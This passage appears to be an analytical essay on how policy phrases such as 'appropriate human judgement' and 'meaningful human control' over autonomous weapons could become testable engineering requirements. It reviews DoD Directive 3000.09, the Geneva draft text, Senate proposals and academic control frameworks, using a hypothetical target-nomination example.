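# Turning "Appropriate Human Judgement" over Autonomous Weapons into Testable Engineering Requirements

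## Why "appropriate human judgement" is hard to test

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has set U.S. policy on these weapons since 2012. The central rule of its 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and many of them want a binding rule in similar words.

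Such a rule is hard to test as it stands. A test engineer has to put an operator in front of a console, record something, and decide whether the weapon passed, but the policy doesn't specify what to record or what result would be good enough. Attempts to be more exact have tended to replace one vague adjective with another. In April 2016, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked that people have "sufficient information" about the weapon, the targets and the context, and "sufficient time" to decide whether an attack is lawful (CNAS, 2016). This is some progress, because an engineer could at least examine information and time. But the engineer would still need to know how many seconds are sufficient, and for which decision.

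The same difficulty arises with targeting decision-support systems, which propose targets but leave people to decide whether to attack. Although the operator formally makes the decision, they may in practice be doing supervisory control, which means monitoring an automated process and intervening when needed. People who do this work are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what the automation misses, despite available evidence to the contrary. For example, an operator might approve a strike on a "missile launcher" when the screen plainly shows a crane, or overlook a launcher because the software did not mark it.

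### When the person decides

People can stand in several relations to a weapon, and each gives a tester something different to measure.

In the most familiar arrangement, which academic writers call having a human "in the loop", a person must approve each attack. The Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches this to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

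A weapon with a person "on the loop" selects and engages targets by itself unless the operator stops it. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with defences of this type, which protect ships, vehicles and bases against missiles and rockets that may arrive too fast for people to respond. The operators decide when to switch the system on, watch it work and can turn it off, but they do not approve each target.

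Finally, a person might do no more than set limits on the weapon beforehand. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the Geneva talks, gives the examples of a weapon that can operate only inside the grounds of an enemy headquarters and one whose sensors respond only to signals characteristic of a military object, such as an enemy radar. The Israeli Harpy drone has hunted radars in roughly the second way since the early 1990s.

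If a person approves each attack, there is a timestamped record of a human decision for every target. If the person can only veto attacks, the record is much weaker, because an operator who watched closely and agreed with every engagement produces the same log as one who was asleep. If people set limits beforehand, they may have made their decision hours earlier in a planning room, and it concerned an area and a class of object, so there is no human decision about the particular target to examine.

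The hardware also does not determine which arrangement applies. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, who can intervene in a mission that the drone can otherwise complete alone. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator makes the final decision on each target. Testers would learn little about one of these modes by testing the other.

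### "Judgement" and "control"

The American phrase, the older of the two main ones, dates from the 2012 directive. Paul Scharre led the working group that produced the directive, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023), a commentary on the revised text.

The rival phrase, "meaningful human control", first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36 about its own government's policy. Ministers had promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control, while the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors. Article 36 thought the promise too weak to exclude this. Nobody expects to field a weapon for which no human has set any parameters, so if setting parameters counts as control, every weapon is under control and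 requiring control rules out nothing. The group therefore added "meaningful" and asked for control "over individual attacks". In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) said that control must at least be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

The phrase spread quickly and became less precise. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, pointed out in 2014 that people had begun to leave off its ending, so it was no longer clear whether they wanted control over weapon systems, the critical functions of those systems, or individual attacks. A tester would have to examine different things in each case. Human Rights Watch (2018) told the Geneva meeting that by 2018 most states were using the words "human control", a few preferred "intervention" or "judgment", and some had added "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" to make clear that the control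 should not be illusory.

The United States has resisted the term "control" throughout, and one of its reasons is about timing, not just about wording. *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016), a US statement to the same talks, says that the relationship between people and machine runs through the whole development and use of a weapon and "is not limited to the moment of a decision to engage". (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems and the CCW is the conventional weapons treaty.) On this view, an officer who chooses the area, time and type of target has exercised judgement even if nobody intervenes afterwards.

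The other reason is that a person can have control without judgment, and vice versa. In its 2018 paper, the United States described an operator who has meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon but only presses a button by reflex to approve the strikes it recommends. Such an operator exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". In the opposite case, an Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns control once the danger has passed. The pilot loses control for a few seconds, but the system does what the pilot wanted by preventing a crash. Automating routine tasks can also give an operator more time to think about the wider situation.

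Roughly, control is what a person can make the machine do or stop doing, and judgement is the thinking that goes into a decision to use force. Control is easier to test. An engineer can check whether an abort switch works and how long it takes, but those checks don't show whether an operator who left the switch alone thought before doing so.

The dispute is still open. In March 2026 the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), while more than 70 states supported a binding standard of control. The November talks left open whether any future rules will be binding, according to the broadcaster CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

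The two sides still agree that an operator who presses a button only because a computer said so is not exercising enough control. Article 36 uses this example to show control that isn't meaningful, and Washington uses it to show control without judgement. Horowitz and Scharre describe a more extreme case, in which a person sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button every time a light bulb goes on. Nobody thinks this is good enough, so any test of meaningful control or appropriate judgement should fail that person. Designing such a test is hard because, as long as the machine is right, that person and a careful operator who agrees with the machine press the same button at the same moments. They differ in what they would do if the machine were wrong.

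### What a testable requirement contains

Engineers largely agree on what makes a requirement testable. For example, a braking requirement might be that a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour on dry, level asphalt shall stop within 40 metres in each of ten runs. This requirement has a measured quantity (stopping distance), a threshold (40 metres), a set of conditions (the speed and the road), and a test that can show failure (ten runs, where the car fails if it exceeds 40 metres in any of them). If any of the four is missing, two honest engineers can examine the same car and disagree about whether it passed.

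The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" supplies none of them. The directive calls for "concrete, testable requirements" in other areas, but it contains none for judgement.

The missing threshold is deliberate. The United States explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right amount of human judgement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. A fighter pilot may have a few seconds to fire, whereas lawyers, staff and commanders may review a strike on a fixed target over a much longer period, so a single minimum time for both would be absurd. This variation is a reason not to set one number for all weapons, but it does not show that a given weapon, in stated conditions, should have no number. Brakes also perform differently on ice, so engineers specify the road surface in the requirement.

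The missing quantity is the deeper problem, because nobody can observe judgement directly. A tester has to measure a countable proxy instead, such as the seconds an operator spends on a decision. Proxies are common in engineering and most cause no trouble, but using them requires distinguishing verification from validation. The directive uses the phrase "verification and validation" throughout without defining it. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification captures what people wanted.

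A proxy can pass the first check and fail the second. Suppose an engineer writes that a trained operator must press a button before every shot in 500 simulated engagements, and that one shot without a press is a failure. This requirement has a quantity, a threshold, conditions and a test. The team runs the 500 engagements and finds 500 presses, so the system meets its specification and verification is complete. But the operator in the trials was the person with the light bulb. The measurements were correct and the specification was wrong, so testing another 5,000 engagements against it would not reveal the fault.

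We need separate evidence to tell whether a proxy measures human judgement, such as whether operators who score well on it also notice when the machine has picked the wrong target. Without that evidence, a pass mark can do some harm, because it gives designers and operators a reason to reach the required score, and there may be easier ways to reach it than by thinking.

### A running example

In a hypothetical example, a targeting decision-support system nominates 1,000 objects for attack. One trained operator reviews them one at a time. For each object, the screen shows an image, the software's label and a short reason for the label, and the operator approves or rejects the nomination. No attack can go ahead without approval.

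Of the 1,000 nominations, 950 are right and 50 (5%) are wrong. A wrong one might be a vegetable lorry labelled "rocket launcher". The operator does not know which nominations are wrong or how many there are. The test team does, because it planted the errors, which testers call seeded errors, when it assembled the set. In a real operation, nobody would have this information at the moment of decision.

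The operator can fail by approving a wrong nomination or by rejecting a right one. The first error may kill the driver of the lorry. The second lets a real rocket launcher go, which also has bad consequences, so an operator who rejected everything would be useless.

A weapon that acted on these approvals would count as semi-autonomous under the American definitions because a person selects every target, but the rule about human judgement would still cover it. This case is also favourable for measurement because every target has a recorded decision and a known right answer. A measure that does not work here is unlikely to work for an operator who has only a veto.

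An engineer might try any of four requirements on this system. The thresholds, like the system, are invented. The conditions are the same for each requirement: a trained operator, the real screen, and all 1,000 nominations within one eight-hour shift.

- Minimum decision time: the console's clock must show at least 20 seconds between the appearance of a nomination and the operator's decision on it, and one faster decision is a failure.
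- Override rate, the share of machine recommendations that the operator rejects or changes: this must come to at least 5%, or 50 of the 1,000 nominations.
- Explanation: using only what the screen shows, the operator must correctly sort at least 90 of a sample of 100 nominations, half of them right and half wrong.
- Automation bias limit: the operator must approve no more than 5 of the 50 wrong nominations when the screen also shows evidence against them.

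## What official texts require and what they leave blank

Some official texts on autonomous weapons are more useful to an engineer than their best-known phrases suggest. A few clauses name something a tester can measure, such as the area in which a weapon may attack, and let a commander set the limit. Most clauses about the operator's thinking only describe it with an adjective and don't name anything a tester can measure.

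### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's central rule is that weapons "will be designed to allow" appropriate judgement, so designers can comply by giving people the opportunity to exercise it. A console that shows a clear image of each target allows judgement even if the operator approves everything without looking.

The U.S. Department of Defense directive also requires the military services to certify that operators have had training in exercising appropriate judgement, and it requires anyone who uses such a weapon to do so "with appropriate care". An inspector can check that a certificate exists, but the directive does not set the score a trainee needs to earn one.

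The clause on time and place is much closer to a testable requirement because time and area can be measured. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do this, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The directive sets no limits on time or area, but the commander sets them for each mission. The tests must reflect realistic operations against an enemy who adapts.

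Suppose a commander allows a drone to attack radars inside a square with sides of 5 kilometres for 30 minutes. Testers could fly it 200 times, and in 100 of those flights move the radar out of the square or let the 30 minutes expire before the drone can strike. The drone must break off or call the operator in all 100, and a single strike outside the limits fails the test. These numbers are invented, but an engineer could specify them without departing from the directive, and two engineers would agree on whether the drone had passed.

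Such a test shows whether the drone obeys its limits, but not whether the commander chose them well. The drone would pass even if the square contained a civilian airport with its own radar. The directive also lets the drone ask the operator for more input, but sets no minimum for the time or information the operator must have when the request arrives. A prompt reading "Continue?" with four seconds left to respond would satisfy the wording.

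The directive's rules on interfaces have a good purpose, which is to let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An engineer could turn some of this into an ordinary usability test. The test might require at least 19 of 20 trained operators to state correctly which steps they must perform and which the weapon will perform by itself. The directive itself uses this division of work to illustrate an understandable interface, but doesn't set a pass rate.

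However, these features concern the machine, and the operator also needs evidence about the target. In the running example, the screen could report that the software was working normally and waiting for approval without ever showing the picture of the vegetable lorry. Every operator would understand this screen but be unable to catch the error. A strict reviewer could use the stated purpose, but not the listed features, to argue that the operators weren't making informed decisions.

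The rule on explanations has a similar weakness. It requires the weapon's technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". A software specialist who can explain how the system classifies vehicles might be enough to satisfy "explainable by". The rule does not require anyone to tell the operator who has to decide about the lorry why the software classified it as a rocket launcher.

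The directive requires clear procedures for switching a weapon off but sets no time limit. Its definition of an operator-supervised weapon comes closer to setting one, because it requires that operators be able to stop engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails. If a weapon can hit a second target three seconds after the first, an abort that takes five seconds is too late to save the second. An engineer could therefore work out a maximum abort time once someone decided how much damage was unacceptable.

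### Who is supposed to fill the gaps

A document of some 25 pages that covers guided munitions, ships' defences and armed drones cannot fairly be expected to include all these numbers. The department assigns much of the missing detail to named officials. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy, and of testable requirements for every non-AI part of a weapon.

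For AI, that under secretary and the department's chief digital and AI officer must write "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the department's AI ethical principles. Under one of these principles, which the department adopted in 2020, its personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". Taken literally, the directive requires the two officials to turn something very close to human judgement into testable requirements. It sets no deadline and does not require them to publish the result.

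The directive also defines an event for which a requirement could set a threshold. An "unintended engagement" is a use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend as targets. A strike on the vegetable lorry would presumably qualify, since the operator meant to hit a rocket launcher, and a test team could count such strikes in a trial. The department wants the probability of unintended engagements reduced to "acceptable levels", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets, but it does not give a number for "acceptable".

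### Senior review

Most new kinds of autonomous weapon need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

At the development stage, the officials check that the design includes what commanders and operators will need to exercise appropriate judgement. Before fielding, they must verify that the weapon's capabilities, interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow that judgement. This is the nearest the directive comes to a test of human judgement, because a demonstration can fail. But the officials assess the demonstration against the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so an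 engineer cannot learn from the review what the phrase means.

The department exempts many weapons from this stage. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, including one that acts on the approvals in the running example, so no senior panel has to see a demonstration of that operator's judgement. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided they target equipment and not people. The restriction to equipment probably explains this exemption, but the operators of these defences have the least time to think, so a demonstration of their judgement would be particularly informative.

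The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress has enacted a provision titled "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09", according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

### The directive in 2026

The directive's future became uncertain in January 2026. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) said this order implied that the department would reassess earlier restraints. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said the department's January AI memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate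 human judgement.

Later documents fit poorly with that reading. In March the Congressional Research Service (2026) still took its definitions of autonomous weapons from the directive and gave January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest update. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That order suggests the directive was still in force.

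The 90 days ended on 3 September. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and it isn't publicly clear whether the department met the deadline. The 2023 text is the latest known version.

The president's memorandum gives little indication of what a new version of the directive would require of operators. Its paragraph on the directive mentions the chain of command, "operational authorities" and the fast-changing abilities of AI, but not human judgement. Elsewhere, the memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An engineer could test controllability more easily than judgement. The requirement is a little surprising because the same government rejects the word "control" in Geneva, although the memorandum applies the word to a property of the machine.

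The memorandum also orders standardised methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security, which officials had to submit for review within 120 days, by 3 October. These could supply some of the missing measures, but they might cover only how often software may mislabel a lorry, and not how often an operator may accept the wrong label.

The update could also change which systems the directive covers. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and much targeting software runs on separate computers and serves many weapons at once. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people still apply the definition to the drone or munition, although the important choices are increasingly made in the software that commands it. Bondar and Mande would extend the definition to any software agent that can select and engage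 targets without further human intervention. This would close one gap, but software that only proposes targets, as in the running example, would still fall outside the extended definition as long as a person really decides, which the missing test would have to show.

### The Senate's proposal

Congress might write some of these rules into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, which includes rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association, most of this language comes from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

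The directive requires designs that "allow" people to exercise appropriate judgement, whereas the committee's draft would have the department "ensure personnel exercise" it. A tester can use a good screen as evidence that a weapon allows judgement, but would have to observe operators to show that they exercise it. If courts or inspectors took the word "ensure" seriously, approving everything without looking would count as a failure to comply.

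The committee also lists features a weapon must have. Operators must be able to supervise it and to intervene or end its operation, and fail-safe mechanisms must enable manual control. The people controlling it must receive adequate monitoring data, and the system must record the data and logic behind its selection of targets.

In the Arms Control Association's account, none of these features has a numerical requirement. A tester can still check whether several of them are present. For instance, a team could cut the data link or feed the software a corrupted image and see whether the operator can take manual control. A time limit and a list of faults would make the check stronger. "Adequate" monitoring data is harder to test, since an engineer would need to know what the operator has to work out from it.

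The requirement to keep records is the easiest to audit. In the running example, investigators could check whether each of the 1,000 nominations has an image, a label and the software's reason. They might learn, for example, that the software labelled the lorry a rocket launcher because of the pipes on its roof. But they could not tell from these records whether the operator looked at the pipes, unless the console also recorded what the operator opened and for how long.

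The committee would also create a repository of incidents, covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository would show what goes wrong in use, which could eventually help somebody choose a pass mark, though it doesn't set one itself. It would undercount the errors that matter most here, because an operator's approval of a wrong target won't be reported if nobody discovers the mistake. A count of incidents is also hard to interpret without the number of engagements, since ten errors in 100 attacks is a much worse record than ten in 10,000.

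On testing, the draft would put the existing senior review into law and specify evaluation criteria. The Pentagon's operational test office, which faces a large proposed budget cut, would have to ensure that weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The draft copies that wording from the directive, and it concerns how the weapon performs.

One provision does have a clear threshold, which is zero. The committee would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Lawmakers apparently find it easier to write an exact limit when they want to ban something than when they want to require an appropriate amount of it.

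The committee's rules are part of the Senate's authorisation bill, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists as S. 4784. The House has its own bill, H.R. 8800, which the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* tracks through floor debate. The Senate rules will bind only if both chambers agree on a text that includes them and that text becomes law.

### Britain and NATO

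Britain's Ministry of Defence uses the standard "appropriate human oversight" in its rules on military AI, Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. The ministry's wider policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". Article 36 had coined the phrase "meaningful human control" to criticise the ministry.

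NATO's principles for military AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A British engineer working with American allies might therefore have to satisfy requirements for "oversight", "control", "involvement", "judgment" and "care", most of them qualified by "appropriate". Oversight might be tested by measuring whether somebody watches the weapon and can step in, and judgement by measuring how well that person decides, but "appropriate" does not set a pass mark for any of these terms.

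### The Geneva draft

The states negotiating in Geneva have tried to combine the rival terms. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025 from the Group of Governmental Experts that runs the talks, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The experts had provisional consensus on this wording, but no part of the text was final until they agreed on all of it.

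Unlike the directive, the draft lists measures for meeting its general standard. Under the draft, states should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements it can undertake by itself. A tester can measure each of these. For example, if a state set the limit at three engagements, the tester could present the weapon with ten valid targets and check that it stopped after three. The draft leaves the number of engagements to the state.

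The draft would also prohibit a weapon from significantly modifying its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during a mission. Engineers could test this by comparing the parameters recorded before and after each trial. They would have to define a significant change, but what to measure and how to measure it are fairly clear.

The deactivation clause says States should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that it has a mechanism for destroying, deactivating or neutralising itself. It gives no time limit for "timely". Because of the "or", a munition that limits its harm by destroying itself after 20 minutes would comply, even if nobody could reconsider and stop it before then.

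The draft addresses automation bias more directly than the American texts do. Under the draft, states should take measures to prevent and mitigate it "as much as possible". The clause covers the right problem but is almost impossible to violate. A state could give operators a one-hour lecture on automation bias and count that as a measure. In the running example, if operators approved 40 of the 50 wrong nominations before the lecture and 38 after it, the state could argue that it had done what was possible.

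The clause would not apply to the running example, because the draft covers only weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. In the example, the operator approves every attack. The draft therefore leaves out operators who receive one machine recommendation after another, even though they have the most opportunities to follow a wrong one. Automation bias can also affect the operators the draft does cover, for instance if they trust a weapon's picture of an area when deciding whether to activate it.

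The December draft uses neither "predictable" nor "explainable". The closest provisions are that people must be able to anticipate the weapon's effects and that states should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces".

Replacing predictability with people's ability to anticipate a weapon's effects may not be a loss. An engineer could test whether a weapon is predictable by running one scenario 100 times and checking whether it behaves the same way each time. To test whether people can anticipate its effects, the engineer would ask commanders before each run what the weapon will hit, then compare their answers with the result. The second test provides more evidence about judgement because it involves the human being. The draft does not require this test, but it does call for realistic simulations to make sure people understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects.

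The loss of explainability is more serious because an operator may understand every button and symbol on an interface and still not know why the weapon classified an object as a target. The draft does not specifically require an explanation of the classification.

Many of the measures also use "should", while the draft uses firmer language only for prohibitions that largely restate existing law, such as the ban on attacking civilians. The experts adopted a consensus report on 4 September 2026. At the treaty's Review Conference in November, governments agreed to more talks.

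### Is the vagueness useful?

As the United States argued in 2018, different weapons call for different amounts of human judgement. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, treats it as a myth that the directive requires a human "in the loop", and explains that those words were left out intentionally. The article also notes that it is easier to imagine demonstrating that an autonomous weapon can accurately target enemy ships or planes than that it can judge whether an individual person is a combatant. A flexible standard lets reviewers approve the first kind of weapon and demand far more human involvement in the second.

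Critics think the flexibility weakens the rule too much. In *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic welcomes the mention of human judgement but objects that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version makes clear what an "appropriate level" is. The clinic also notes that the senior review lacks transparency and that the review requirement appears never to have been used.

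Vague standards can become more exact through use. Drivers must take "reasonable care", and after many court cases lawyers have a fair idea of what this means. If the Pentagon published even brief reasons for approving some weapons and rejecting others, engineers could begin to infer what "appropriate" requires. They can't do this if the decisions are secret or if none have been made.

However, the directive's clause on time and area shows that a general policy can produce a testable requirement without fixing the numbers. The department names the quantities, and the commander sets the limits for each mission. The department could treat judgement similarly by requiring each weapon programme to choose a measure of operator performance, set a threshold for the intended use, and justify both before trials begin. A ship's defences and a system that nominates people for attack would then have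 different thresholds, as the defenders of flexible wording want.

This table compares the main clauses with the four parts of a testable requirement. The Senate entries follow the Arms Control Association's summary, and the British entry covers only the standard's key phrase.

| Clause | Measured quantity | Threshold | Conditions | Test that can show failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive: design for human judgement | None | "Appropriate" | The weapon's planned use | Demonstration before fielding, only for weapons under senior review; no pass mark |
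| Directive: limits on engagements | Time and area | Set by the commander for each mission | Realistic operations against an adaptive enemy | Yes, once the commander sets limits; number of trials not stated |
| Directive: interfaces | None | "Readily understandable" | Trained operators | Senior review checks it; no method given |
| Directive: deactivation | None | "Clear" procedures | Trained operators | A trial is possible; no time limit |
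| Senate: human judgement | None | "Appropriate" | None given | None given |
| Senate: intervention and fail-safes | Presence of the feature | Must be present; no speed given | None given | Inspection or a trial with planted faults |
| Senate: monitoring data | None | "Adequate" | None given | None given |
| Senate: records of target selection | Presence of the record | Must be present | None given | Audit of the records |
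| Senate: incident repository | Failures, unintended behaviour, near misses | None | None given | None; it collects data |
| UK: human oversight | None | "Appropriate" | None | None |
| Geneva: limits on operation | Target types, duration, area, number of engagements | Left to states | Circumstances of use | Yes, once a state sets limits |
| Geneva: changes to mission parameters | Change in the parameters | Not "significantly" | No human intervention | Comparison before and after a trial |
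| Geneva: deactivation | Time, by implication | "Timely" | None | A trial is possible; self-destruction is an alternative |
| Geneva: automation bias | None | "As much as possible" | None | None |

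## Frameworks that break human control into criteria

Scholars and research institutes have tried to define human control more precisely by breaking it into criteria. Horowitz and Scharre's 2015 primer proposes three: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon; they know enough to tell whether an attack is lawful; and good design, testing and training let them control the weapon effectively. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) proposes four: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action and a chance to intervene in time; and accountability.

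Lists like these identify what an engineer should examine, but they set no limits. Roff and Moyes accept that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the context. Only another machine could intervene within a picosecond, which is a trillionth of a second. Cook's test of control covers time, geography and discernment. Time and geography are easy to measure in hours and kilometres, but discernment needs a definition before anyone can score it.

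### Levels of control

*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) ranks five arrangements of human control by how much of the work the person does, and judges each one. Noel Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of academics. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini later adapted the ranking and added rules to it.

| Level | Arrangement | Sharkey's verdict | Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule |
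|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | Default |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable | Possible for targets planned in advance, or where no civilians are present |
| 4 | Software selects a target and attacks unless a person vetoes it | Unacceptable | Possible for purely defensive weapons that target equipment |
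| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no human involvement | Unacceptable | Ruled out, unless the area and time are so narrow that people have in effect chosen the target |

Sharkey bases his verdicts on the psychology of reasoning. People reason both automatically and deliberately, and automatic reasoning is faster and starts first. It fills gaps with a plausible story, so an operator may think that people loading muckrakes onto a truck are loading rifles. It also ignores whatever is out of view, so an operator may mistake a man firing a rifle for an enemy without looking around and seeing the wolf hunting his goats. Deliberate reasoning could correct these mistakes, but stress and hurry disrupt it. Sharkey therefore rejects arrangements in which the software offers a single answer or the operator has only a short time to object.

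The running example is at level 3, so it would fail Sharkey's standard however well the operator performed. If the designers changed the screen to show ten nominations at once and let the operator choose which to attack, the system would be at level 2, which might be acceptable. But the operator could tick all ten boxes without looking. Discussing a similar ranking, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) write in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that a system at level 2 or 3 could be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one if people only rubber-stamp the machine's choices.

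An inspector can work out the level from the console in a few minutes. To find out whether anyone deliberates, a tester has to watch operators at work. Sharkey also lists five conditions that the operator or commander should meet, and these are more useful for that purpose:

- full awareness of the target area and the situation when the attack begins
- the ability to notice and react to changes since the planning
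- active mental participation in the attack
- enough time to deliberate about the target, the need for the attack and the harm it might cause
- a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack.

Testers can measure the time for deliberation and the speed of an abort, although Sharkey gives no number for either. Active participation has no obvious unit of measurement. Requiring "full" awareness sets a threshold, but no operator could reach it.

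### What the person is there to do

Amoroso and Tamburrini derive three roles for a human being from the reasons for wanting one involved at all. As a fail-safe actor, the person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. This safeguard is needed because machines make mistakes that people would not. In tests designed to fool it, image-recognition software has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. As an "accountability attractor", the person has enough knowledge and control for a court to hold them responsible if the weapon does what would otherwise be a war crime. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a human being, not an artefact, makes decisions about other people's lives.

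The fail-safe role is the easiest to test. In the running example, a tester can count how many of the 50 wrong nominations the operator stops. To test accountability, an auditor can check who approved each strike, what that person knew and whether they had the authority to refuse, though only a court could decide whether they were guilty. Moral agency seems to have no test, because an operator who catches every mislabelled lorry may still give no thought to the people inside the real rocket launchers.

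Amoroso and Tamburrini think that no single level of human control suits every weapon, so they propose if-then "bridge rules" that set the level according to what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. For example, level 4 is enough for a weapon that only defends against equipment, such as incoming missiles, in a sufficiently structured setting. States would have to agree on each exception, and levels 1 and 2 would apply to everything else. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering for hours or learning, would push it towards the higher levels of human control.

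These rules give an engineer the conditions of use, which most frameworks leave out. They also explain why Amoroso and Tamburrini sometimes allow level 3 when Sharkey never does. If planners have already chosen a bridge as the target, the operator who approves the strike only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. But the "then" part of the rule specifies how control is arranged, not how well the operator must perform, so a weapon could satisfy it even if the operator with the right to approve each attack missed every error.

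### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask how the behaviour of the whole system, people and machines together, relates to human reasons and understanding. They set two necessary conditions, which *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes as follows.

Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature but does not move when only the humidity changes. A targeting system that tracked the right reasons would likewise hold its fire when children walked up to a rocket launcher, but the launcher's colour would not affect its decision.

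Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or interacts with the system must have a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does and what effects it could have. A tester could check this with something like an oral exam. Because one person is enough, and that person can be a designer, an engineer at the factory could meet the condition while the operator at the console understood nothing. Tracing alone would therefore not exclude the person who fires whenever a light bulb goes on.

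Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derive four "actionable properties" from these two abstract conditions. The most concrete is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Carmakers already define the roads and conditions in which an automated car can drive itself, and this property adds the situations in which a system ought to operate. For a weapon, the domain might be open desert in daylight with nobody within 300 metres of the target. A tester could then present the weapon with scenes inside and outside the domain and count the attacks outside it.

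Another property requires the people and the software to have appropriate and compatible representations, which roughly means compatible pictures of the situation and of each other. A tester could pause an exercise, ask the operator which objects the software will treat as targets, and compare the answer with the software's list. The team would have to decide how many disagreements to allow.

The two remaining properties concern responsibility. A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, so an operator with two seconds to react and no off switch should not be blamed for a bad strike. Some researchers have tried to calculate a person's share of responsibility with a formula. The AI's actions should also have explicit links to the actions of people who know they are morally responsible. An auditor could look for these links in logs and signed orders,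 but a signature is weak evidence that the signer was thinking about responsibility.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use automated cars and hiring software as their cases. Unlike a weapon, neither normally faces an enemy trying to push it outside its domain.

### Limits on the weapon, the surroundings and the interaction

Boulanin and colleagues wrote a framework for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). It is closer to ordinary engineering and starts from the premise that an autonomous weapon's surroundings trigger it, so the person who switches it on doesn't know exactly what it will hit, when or where. In this framework, control measures should reduce this uncertainty or compensate for it.

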